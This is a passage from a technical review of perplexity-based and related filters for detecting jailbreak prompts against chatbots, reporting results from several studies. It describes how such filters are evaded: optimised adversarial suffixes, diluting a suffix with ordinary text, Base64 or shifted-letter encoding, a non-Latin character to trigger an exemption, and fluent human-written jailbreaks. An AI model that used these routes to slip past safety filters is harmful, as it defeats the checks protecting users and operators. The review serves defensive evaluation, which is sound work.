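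They also argued that few attackers would know as much as their test assumed. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret, and anyone who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing, so they don't need a suffix. The second point is hard to dispute, but secrecy is weaker protection. Text that one language model predicts well is usually easy for others to predict, so an attacker can practise on a similar model.

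Jain and colleagues left open whether better search methods would change the result. Better methods soon did, at least for an easy target. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies defences meant to stop a model from writing the word "purple". It reports that perplexity perfectly separated ordinary suffixes from natural prompts, but that suffixes adapted to the filter had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

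### Adding the length of the prompt

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score prompts. Their filter can therefore screen prompts for any chatbot, including one that does not reveal its token probabilities. They published the paper in August and revised it in November. The figures here come from the revised version.

They ran the search by Zou and colleagues on Vicuna for 67 harmful requests and kept 20 suffixes for each. With the string from which each search started, this gave 1,407 machine-made prompts and took 50 hours on one graphics processor. They added 79 jailbreaks written by people who claimed to have used them successfully on GPT-4. For comparison they took 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven collections:

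| Ordinary prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| General instructions (Tapir) | 116,862 |
| Science and logic questions (Platypus) | 24,926 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 11,873 |
| Instructions about Python code | 10,000 |
| People's messages in conversations with GPT-4 (Puffin) | 6,994 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 3,270 |
| Passages from documents (DocRED) | 998 |

Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of them except the starting strings were above 200. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text. But some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, such as a few words of code or a phrase in another language. One-word messages like "ok" and "433" had no perplexity, presumably because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

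Prompt length can help separate attacks with long suffixes from short, harmless prompts that also have high perplexity. In an invented example, a misspelt search phrase has five tokens and a perplexity of 8,000, and an attack has 45 tokens and a perplexity of 3,000. Any perplexity threshold that catches the attack also flags the search phrase. A rule that flags only prompts with more than 20 tokens and a perplexity above 1,000 catches the attack without flagging the search phrase.

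Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length instead of writing such a rule by hand. They used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the perplexity is above 500 and whether the prompt has more than 25 tokens. Each path through the questions ends in a number that counts for or against the prompt being an attack. LightGBM builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the prompt's score. The classifier flags prompts that score above a cut-off.

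Alon and Kamfonas used half of the attacks and 70% of the ordinary prompts for training. They split the rest equally between a validation set, which they used to choose the cut-off, and a test set.

### What the F2 score shows

They chose the cut-off that gave the best F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

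The weighting is easier to see in numbers of prompts. If the filter catches C attacks, misses M and raises A false alarms, the same formula becomes

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + A)

so a missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas chose this balance because they thought it worse to miss an attack than to reject a harmless prompt. Someone running a public chatbot, where almost all prompts are harmless, might well choose differently.

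On the test set, the classifier had an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000, which was close to the best single threshold for the data. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. According to the paper's text, every miss was a human-written prompt, but its table includes the four missed machine-made attacks. Without the human-written prompts, the classifier's F2 score rises to 99.1%.

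These scores also make it possible to work out the number of false alarms. With 355 attacks caught and 27 missed,

F2 = 1,775 / (1,775 + 108 + A)

and A = 1 is the only whole number that gives both 94.2% here and 99.1% when the 23 human-written prompts are left out. The classifier therefore raised about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. The same reasoning gives approximate figures for the simple thresholds:

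| Rule | F2 | F2 without human-written attacks | Machine-made attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms in about 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | about 355 | about 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 335 | about 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | about 1 |

Taking length into account removed nearly all the false alarms and missed no more attacks than the lower threshold did. But the simple threshold of 1,000 already had a false positive rate of only about 0.2%. It looks bad in the F2 score because 50 false alarms weigh heavily in a test set with fewer than 400 attacks.

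The false positive rate was low largely because of the ordinary prompts chosen. Two thirds came from a single collection of instructions, and only 4% were messages that people had written to a chatbot. If all 50 false alarms had been among the thousand or so chatbot messages in the test set, the false positive rate for real conversation would have been about 5%. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would have been better.

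### The starting strings and other exclusions

Each search began with a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Repetition is easy to predict, as Arora and colleagues showed with repeated phrases, and the prompts with these starting strings had perplexities below 18. Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as attacks. They found that the strings did not make a chatbot comply and pointed out that a defender could memorise them.

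The classifier let through all ten of these prompts in the test set, which the paper counts as correct. Counting them as misses would reduce the share of machine-made attacks caught from 98.9% to 96.2%, and the F2 score without human-written prompts from 99.1% to 96.9%. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to stop attacks that work. It fits less well with the paper's stated aim, which is to sort prompts by intention because malicious users are worth detecting even when they fail.

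The test attacks also closely resemble the training attacks. All the machine-made prompts came from one search program, run with its default settings against one chatbot, and each request appeared with 20 different suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas don't describe any step to keep all the prompts for one request on the same side of the split between training and test data. A classifier that receives only two numbers per prompt can't memorise wording, so any overlap probably matters less than it would for a larger classifier. But the test provides little evidence about suffixes from a different or longer search, and Alon and Kamfonas warn that more search time could change the perplexities.

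There were only 79 human-written malicious prompts, but adding more would not have helped the classifier detect them. They lie among the ordinary prompts on a plot of perplexity against length, so a classifier that uses these two features cannot tell them apart.

### Two filters with different blind spots

| | Jain and colleagues | Alon and Kamfonas |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | The protected chatbot | GPT-2 |
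| What the filter uses | Perplexity of the prompt or of each 10-token window | Perplexity and length of the prompt |
| How they set it | Highest value among plain harmful requests | Training on known attacks and ordinary prompts |
| Machine-made attacks caught | 99% to 100% on each chatbot | 98.9% |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 6.3% (whole prompt), 8.9% (windowed) | About 0.004% |
| Attacker who knows of the filter | Tested | Not tested |

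The two false positive rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but they are not directly comparable because the thresholds were set differently. Jain and colleagues put theirs just above the perplexity of plain requests, so any slightly odd instruction will exceed it. Alon and Kamfonas had examples of attacks and could put the boundary close to them, where there are few ordinary prompts. This helps only as long as new attacks resemble the old ones. A suffix with a perplexity of 150 might exceed the first threshold, depending on the chatbot, but its perplexity would be lower than that of every real attack Alon and Kamfonas trained on.

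The classifier is also vulnerable to the dilution described above, because it uses perplexity averaged over the whole prompt. If an attacker puts 500 ordinary words before the suffix, the prompt is long and has low perplexity, like most harmless long prompts. A windowed filter can catch this attack, but it does not use length, so it may flag the short, odd messages that the classifier has learned to allow. Neither team tried combining windows with length.

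Both studies used models that are now old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the chatbots were small even for 2023. Neither the thresholds nor the trained decision trees would carry over to a newer scoring model.

### Later tests of the same filters

Other researchers soon compared their own defences with these filters. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs, scoring prompts with GPT-2 and setting the threshold at the maximum perplexity in AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed the method of Jain and colleagues, with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) scored prompts with the protected chatbot and set a threshold that would flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

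| Study | Optimised suffixes on Vicuna | Other attacks on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Success fell from 100% to 0% | Success of five types unchanged, at 40% to 100% |
| Chao and colleagues | Success fell from 80% to 3% | Success of two readable types unchanged, at 69% and 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Chatbot or filter refused 100% | Chatbot or filter refused 1.4% to 54% of five types |

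All three confirm that the filters stop the original suffixes, whichever model computes the perplexity. Hu and colleagues' result is the most useful to an operator because they also measured the false positive rate, which was 5.8% on a sample of only 100 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. None of the three adapted their attacks to the filters, and Chao and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

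Chao and colleagues also tried a newer attack that places an optimised suffix in a long handwritten template. Its success rate hardly changed on Vicuna, from 89% to 88%, and fell only from 90% to 73% on Llama-2. This is likely due in part to the attack's length, which on Llama-2 was about 800 tokens per attempt, compared with fewer than 70 for the original suffix attack. A filter that averaged over the whole prompt would therefore have included much more ordinary text in its average.

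Alon and Kamfonas had suggested that perplexity might also help detect encoded requests, such as those in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It worked poorly in tests by Hu and colleagues. Vicuna with a perplexity filter refused 43% of Base64 requests, and Llama-2 with the filter refused only 4%, even counting refusals by the chatbots themselves. One possible explanation is that Base64 text, though unreadable to people, does not have very high perplexity because it uses only 64 characters. A model that has recognised the format needs at most about 6 bits per character, while a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits.

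The 2023 method remained in use as a baseline. *SafeBehavior* (2025) still scores prompts with GPT-2 and takes its threshold from AdvBench. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of readable attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of the five thresholds tested, as Alon and Kamfonas had warned.

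## False alarms and finer scores, 2023–2026

A perplexity filter works well only if the scoring model predicts ordinary users' text well, and it often doesn't. People send one-word replies, paste in error messages, misspell words and write in hundreds of languages. The 2023 tests included little of this because most of their harmless prompts were tidy English.

### Harmless text with high perplexity

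Very short messages score high because the first token is hard to predict and makes up much of the average. Suppose the first token has a surprisal of 10 nats and every later one has 3. A two-token prompt then has a perplexity of about 665, a ten-token prompt about 40, and a hundred-token prompt about 22.

Short texts are also difficult for related detectors. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information*, by Chen, Du and colleagues, describes a detector for universal triggers in the input of text classifiers. An extra check before the main test roughly halved the detector's error rate on short texts. Its best false positive rate was 6.8%.

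*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists code, web addresses and mathematics as naturally high in perplexity and so likely to cause false positives. Some of this text is unpredictable for any model. If a web address contains a random identifier of 11 characters from an alphabet of 64, the identifier takes 66 bits to encode, however good the model is. If it is split into six tokens, it averages 11 bits per token, a perplexity of about 2,000. Passwords and serial numbers have the same effect. Most code and mathematics is more regular, so its perplexity depends on how much of it was in the scoring model's training data.

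A misspelling is surprising in itself, and the tokeniser also breaks it into several pieces, as it does with words in languages that were rare in its training text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) give the example of a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2 splits into six tokens.

Splitting does not always raise perplexity, because the later pieces of a character or word are often easy to predict from the first. An unfamiliar word with a total surprisal of 24 bits has a perplexity of 4,096 when split into two tokens but 16 when split into six. A filter with a single threshold may therefore flag many harmless prompts in one poorly covered language and hardly any in another.

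Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how often a windowed perplexity filter flags harmless prompts that have high perplexity. They drew harmless prompts for three test sets from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of instructions. In the first set, these prompts had perplexities matching those of fairly readable attacks. The targets for the other two sets were two and three times as high. They tuned the filter's threshold for each set to get the best balance of precision and recall. With 15-token windows, the filter flagged 37% of the harmless prompts in the first set, 49% in the second and 99% in the third.

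These prompts are deliberately harder than ordinary traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also excluded Swahili and Finnish to avoid "extreme tokenization artifacts". The problem probably arises because both languages build long words from many parts, but people who write in them use chatbots too. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false positive rates across languages, though they give only one rate for all languages combined. Wenzek and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language when they sorted web pages, and a chatbot operator could do the same after identifying each prompt's language.

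### What a false positive rate means in real traffic

If a share π of all prompts are attacks, and a filter has recall r and false positive rate f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Jain and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 6.3% for whole prompts. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks and a filter with that rate catches all of them, it also flags 6,294 harmless prompts, so only about 1.6% of the flagged prompts are attacks.

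| False positive rate | Precision with 1 attack in 1,000 prompts | Precision with 42 attacks in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 1.6% | 41% |
| 1% | 9% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 98% |

The last column uses the proportion of attacks in another test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues. They chose that proportion to resemble real chatbot logs, where they estimate that 3% to 10% of messages are toxic or unsafe. But most toxic messages contain no optimised suffix, so the proportion of prompts that a perplexity filter could usefully catch is probably much lower.

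If each prompt carries the same independent risk, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day has a 73% chance of at least one false alarm that day when the false alarm rate is 6.3%, and an 18% chance when it is 1%. In practice, the risk varies between users. A programmer who pastes in log files may trigger the filter every day, while someone who writes plain English never does.

### Checking again instead of blocking

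Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes detectors that defer uncertain cases to a more expensive model or to a person. Human review is only practical if flags are rare. A service with a million prompts a day and a false positive rate of 6.3% would have about 63,000 false alarms to review daily, which would take over 1,000 hours at a minute each.

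Alshaalan and Rodrigues used LLaMA Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. It took about half a second per prompt, so they tried using perplexity, which is faster to compute, to choose which prompts it had to check. Their test stream had 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, and the harmless ones again had high perplexity by design. When LLaMA Guard checked everything, it caught 85% of the attacks with a precision of 77%. With a windowed perplexity filter in front, the combined system caught 83% with a precision of 78%, and LLaMA Guard had 18% fewer prompts to check. Whole-prompt perplexity was useless as a first stage because, at the setting that best preserved the combined result, it let only eight prompts skip LLaMA Guard.

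The second check also makes mistakes. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested safety systems on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of them on average. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, caught 77.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests.

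Requiring two checks to agree before blocking a prompt reduces false alarms most when the checks wrongly flag different prompts. If a perplexity filter flags 6.3% of harmless prompts and a second check independently flags 14.4% of those, both flag only 0.9% of harmless prompts. A harmless question in Finnish might well have high perplexity but look innocent to a model that understands Finnish. Both checks would probably flag a harmless prompt that imitates a gibberish attack. Requiring agreement also lets more attacks through, because an attack has to get past only one check.

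### Labelling each token

Other researchers tried to reduce the false alarms by changing the score itself, so that it used more than an average. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that labels every token as normal or as part of an attack. (The lead author, Zhengmian Hu, is not the Hu of *Gradient Cuff*.) Hu and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

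They assume that a normal token comes from the language model's distribution and an attack token from a uniform one, in which all V printable tokens are equally likely. A normal token then has its usual surprisal, sᵢ, and an attack token always has log V. Write cᵢ = 0 for a normal token and 1 for an attack token. The method picks the labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ [(1 − cᵢ) sᵢ + cᵢ log V] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

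The first sum favours, for each token, the label whose distribution gives that token the higher probability. The second adds a penalty of λ each time neighbouring tokens have different labels, so attack labels tend to form unbroken runs. The third makes attack labels more or less likely overall, depending on the sign of μ.

Trying every combination of labels would be hopeless, since a prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The first of the two algorithms instead works through the prompt once and keeps two numbers per token: the lowest cost so far if this token is normal, and the lowest cost so far if it is an attack token. Each follows from the previous pair:

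δₜ(c) = aₜ c + min over c′ of [δₜ₋₁(c′) + λ |c − c′|], with aₜ = log V + μ − sₜ

Here costs are relative to labelling everything normal. At the end the algorithm takes the lower of the two numbers and traces back the choices that led to it. In this invented example, log V is 10, λ is 4 and μ is 0:

| Token | Surprisal sₜ | aₜ | Lowest cost if normal | Lowest cost if attack | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
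| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | Normal |
| 2 | 12 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Normal |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 9 | Normal |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 | Normal |
| 5 | 14 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Attack |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Attack |
| 7 | 15 | −5 | 0 | −3 | Attack |
| 8 | 13 | −3 | 0 | −6 | Attack |

A rule applied to each token separately would flag token 2 and pass token 6. Here token 2 counts as a rare word in normal text, because labelling it an attack would reduce the total penalty by 2 but add 8 for the two changes of label. Token 6 counts as part of the attack because of its neighbours.

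The second algorithm uses the same costs but gives probabilities. It assigns each possible labelling a probability proportional to e^(−cost) and adds up the probabilities of all the labellings instead of keeping only the one with the lowest cost. In the example, the probability that token 6 belongs to an attack is about 88%, and the probability that the prompt contains no attack is about 0.2%. Both algorithms take time proportional to the length of the prompt.

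For their main test, Hu and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with λ = 20 and μ = −1. If about 50,000 of its tokens are printable, log V is 10.8 nats, so a token counts towards an attack only if its surprisal is above 9.8. To be flagged, a run of tokens must exceed that level by a total of more than 20 nats at the end of the prompt, or more than 40 in the middle. A single odd token in the middle of a sentence would need a surprisal of about 50 nats to trigger the detector, which removes one of the most common causes of false alarms in filters with short windows.

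Short, odd messages can still cause false alarms. Giving every token the same label avoids the penalty for changing labels, so the whole prompt can count as an attack once its average surprisal is high enough. To keep the first token from causing false alarms, Hu and colleagues give it the same probability under both distributions. But μ is negative by default, so the formula, taken literally, labels every one-token prompt, such as "ok", an attack.

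They tested 107 requests with unreadable suffixes from the search by Zou and colleagues, and 107 plain requests from the same source. Both algorithms classified all 214 correctly. The first algorithm flagged 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix, which is precise enough to show a reviewer where the suffix starts. Larger scoring models located suffixes more accurately, but GPT-2 already classified every prompt correctly, and it runs on an ordinary processor with less than a gigabyte of memory.

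The test gives little evidence about false alarms, because the 107 prompts without a suffix were all plain English requests for harmful things. They included no code, one-word replies or questions in other languages. Hu and colleagues tested only optimised suffixes, and warn that the method assumes a suffix has high perplexity. If a readable suffix has an average surprisal of 5 nats, each extra token adds about 4.8 to the formula's penalty for labelling the suffix an attack, so the method is less likely to flag a longer one.

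### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, detect encoded prompts using only the tokeniser, without a language model. Such prompts include requests written in Base64 or with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. Perplexity filters had done badly on Base64 in the tests reported in *Gradient Cuff*.

Most chatbots' tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Training starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so common words become single tokens. Encoded words are too rare to have their own tokens, so the tokeniser splits them into short pieces. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits an English passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After the letter shift, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any prompt whose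 average number of characters per token is below a threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven sources and encoded each in five ways: binary, Base64, shifted letters, reversed text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. The best threshold ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, and overall accuracy ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%.

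The paper does not state a false positive rate, but one can be estimated from its figures. With the GPT-4o tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for each of four encodings. The results were probably identical because the filter made almost all its errors on the harmless prompts, which were the same each time. Harmless prompts made up half of each comparison, so the false positive rate would be about 0.8%. By the same reasoning, it would be about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds using the same prompts they tested them on, so the rates might be somewhat higher on new prompts.

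They also computed perplexity with three small language models. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded from ordinary prompts, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. Encoded text may have a high surprisal per character, but it is split into short tokens, so the surprisal is spread over more of them and the average per token is lower. Characters per token measures this splitting directly and takes almost no extra computation, because the chatbot has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

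The filter can wrongly flag Chinese and Arabic, which also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a preliminary check with the GPT-2 tokeniser, which splits many non-Latin characters into pieces that are not valid text. Each piece produces at least one symbol when decoded separately, so the decoded text is longer than the original. The three-character Chinese greeting, for example, becomes at least six symbols. English text, encoded or not, stays the same length. A prompt that gets longer is therefore probably in a non-Latin script, and the operator can exempt it from the filter. If the operator exempts every such prompt, however, an attacker could evade the filter by adding one Chinese character to a Base64 request. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded text in non-Latin scripts.

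For prompts that are only partly encoded, they propose sliding a five-token window along the text. They give an example but report no error rates. The window would need a lower threshold than whole prompts do, because a run of short words in ordinary text can fall below the whole-prompt threshold. In the sentence "The plan, if it is to work, needs money", the five tokens of ", if it is to" average 2.6 characters, below that threshold for all four tokenisers.

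This filter was not designed for optimised suffixes, and its paper reports no results on them. It also detects encoded text whether or not the text is malicious. Most of the encoded test prompts were ordinary ones, and a programmer who asks a chatbot to decode a Base64 string will trigger the filter just as an attacker would.

### Adding up small deviations

Some search methods produce readable suffixes, whose tokens are not surprising enough for the method of Hu and colleagues to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for a small but lasting change. Their detector, CPD Online, uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, which is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. They found that entropy tends to rise when a suffix begins and to stay high. They suggest that an attacker benefits from uncertain positions, where many tokens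 would still read naturally.

The detector takes its idea of normal from the chatbot's standing instructions, which are the same for every user. It works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the standing instructions. Take the median, and the median distance from that median, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.
2. For each token of the user's prompt, subtract the median from the entropy Hₜ and divide by the scaled distance, which gives a standardised value Zₜ.
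3. Keep a running total that can't fall below zero: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k).
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

The running total is called CUSUM, and the statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for continuous inspection. The main experiments set k to 0. In an invented example with a threshold of 5, a harmless prompt has a large isolated peak and an attack has many small rises:

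| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, Z | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, W | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, Z | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attack, W | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

The detector raises the alarm at the sixth token of the attack. The last zero before the alarm is at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix starts at the third. A threshold on single values would have flagged the harmless prompt first, because its peak of 3 is higher than any value in the attack.

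Hu and colleagues also add up excesses over a run of tokens, so the two methods are more alike than they look. They differ mainly in the level from which they measure the excess. Hu and colleagues count a token towards an attack only when it is about as improbable as a random one, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues count it whenever the model is more uncertain than it usually is on the standing instructions.

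They tested 1,012 attacks from five search methods against 1,012 harmless prompts with matching perplexities. The table shows F1 scores for their detector and for the best of five window lengths on each chatbot. It also shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

| Chatbot | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC |
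|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity had an F1 score of 0.67 on every chatbot. A rule that flags every prompt gets the same score here, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%.

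The improvement comes from keeping a running total rather than from using entropy. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of surprisals had an F1 score of 0.87 and a running total of entropies 0.82, while thresholds on single tokens scored 0.73 and 0.70. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the standing instructions give it a natural baseline. The token surprisals used to calculate perplexity still carry a useful signal in these attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt loses it.

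CPD Online also produced fewer false alarms as harmless prompts became harder to predict. On the three sets where the windowed filter flagged 37%, 49% and 99% of harmless prompts, CPD Online flagged 29%, 20% and 18%, and it caught 83% or 84% of the attacks in each set. As a first stage for LLaMA Guard, it had a recall of 82% and a precision of 81%, and let 42% of the prompts skip the second check, compared with 18% for the windowed filter. At half a second per prompt, this saves a little over an hour on the whole stream. But LLaMA Guard still checked 58% of the prompts, including at least 56% of the harmless ones. The threshold is therefore far too low for blocking prompts, though it is fine for choosing which ones to check again.

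CPD Online lost its advantage over windows when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one type of attack and then tested on that type. Its average F1 scores were between 0.45 and 0.49, and those of the best windows were 0.01 to 0.02 higher. They tested only suffixes added to a user's prompt, and left attacks at the start of a prompt or in retrieved documents to future work.

Long prompts may also cause false alarms. If the deviations in a harmless prompt are random and average zero, a running total with k = 0 still drifts, and its typical size grows with the square root of the prompt's length. A 10,000-token document would then reach totals about ten times as high as a 100-token prompt. A positive k counteracts the drift, but setting it to 0.5 lowered the F1 score on most of the chatbots, including by 0.10 on Vicuna-13B.

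CPD Online needs no training and almost no extra computation if the operator already runs the chatbot and can read its token probabilities. It can't work with a commercial service that returns only text.

### Recall at a strict false positive rate

An F1 score gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed attack. That may suit a test set with equal numbers of harmless prompts and attacks, but a chatbot might receive a thousand harmless prompts for every attack. AUROC can also be misleading. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and the other 98% score lower than every attack. The detector's AUROC is an excellent 0.98, but it catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

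Akinrele and Gowda found gaps of this kind in real detectors, none of which used perplexity. RoBERTa, a language model they trained as a classifier, had an AUROC of 0.98 on prompts like its training data but a recall of only 55% at a false positive rate of 1%. On unfamiliar data, the figures were 0.87 and 44%. In a test that included harmless prompts with suspicious words such as "ignore", a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 23%. On the same test, the widely available LLM Guard scanner caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%.

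*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also treats recall at a false positive rate of 1% as the figure that matters, here for agents that run every tool output through a detector. It sets the threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for testing. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator must choose a threshold in advance.

By this standard, the evidence for the three refinements is thin. The last column below assumes one attack in 1,000 prompts.

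| Detector | Attacks in the test | Harmless side of the test | False positive rate | Precision in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | Unreadable suffixes | 107 plain requests | 0%, with an upper limit of 2.8% | 3.5% to 100% |
| Characters per token, GPT-4o | Encoded prompts | 19,816 English prompts | About 0.8% | About 11% |
| CPD Online | Readable and unreadable suffixes | 790 prompts with matched perplexity | 29% | 0.3% |

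The upper limit in the first row is the highest false-alarm rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no false alarms in 107 prompts. The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the harmless prompts differ so much. CPD Online had by far the hardest ones and would surely raise fewer false alarms on everyday English. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms but would miss more attacks.

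*Beyond AUROC* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs. It sets target false positive rates of 1% and 5% for detectors that read a model's internal signals. One setting uses 200 prompts from a curated collection to set the threshold and other prompts from the same collection to test the detector. The other uses real users' prompts for both, with no overlap. At a target of 1%, a threshold based on 200 prompts depends on the two highest scores among them, so a couple of odd prompts can move it a long way. It takes 299 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

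## Readable attacks and adaptive attackers, 2023–2026

Every detector described so far looks for text that is odd in form. An attacker can evade such a detector by writing the request in ordinary language, or by learning what the detector measures and adjusting the attack until it passes.

### Why a readable request scores normally

The formula for perplexity doesn't account for the sender's intent or how the answer could be used. Language models' training text includes crime novels, chemistry textbooks and news reports of bombings, so a scoring model predicts fluent sentences about dangerous subjects roughly as well as those about anything else.

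A single fairly unexpected word has little effect on a prompt's perplexity. Suppose a harmful request differs from a harmless one in one word, which has 4 bits more surprisal. In a prompt of n tokens, this raises the perplexity by a factor of 2^(4/n), which is 1.26 for 12 tokens and 1.007 for 400. The perplexities of harmless prompts vary far more than this, so no threshold could pick out even the 26% rise. The surrounding text can also remove the difference by making the harmful word more predictable. For example, "arsenic" is less surprising in a murder mystery than in a message about dinner.

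This is why Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test set. Newer automated attacks can also produce readable text, so the problem is no longer limited to human-written prompts.

### An audit with no detections

*Breaking the Assumptions*, by Aaditya Pratap, Harsh Kasyap and Somanath Tripathy, tests six defences, including a perplexity filter, against readable jailbreaks. The researchers ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on their own workstation, without the moderation that commercial services add. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts are long, about 400 tokens on average, judging by the figures given for another of the defences. The researchers assume that the attacker does not know which defence is in place. A version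 of LLaMA Guard classified whether each answer complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a sample of its classifications.

The auditors tested the perplexity filter on every combination of 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds, for a total of 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

The 346 successes include repeats, because a prompt that works on one model at all five thresholds counts five times. That is an average of about 69 successes per threshold among 600 pairs of prompt and model, compared with 80 without a defence. The counts in the last column are calculated from the audit's percentages, at 500 records per model.

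| Model | Success with no defence | Success with the detector | Successful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% | 260 |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% | 55 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.2% | 6 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All six | 13.3% | 11.5% | 346 |

A detector that never flags a prompt cannot change a model's answers, so the two percentage columns should be the same apart from chance. Some of the difference is probably chance, since chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. DeepSeek's six successes are not a multiple of five, so at least one prompt must have succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others, although the threshold did not change what the model received. But Phi-4's rate fell by more than half, and with 100 prompts in each condition, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 60 tries.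 The two conditions may have differed in some way that the audit does not describe.

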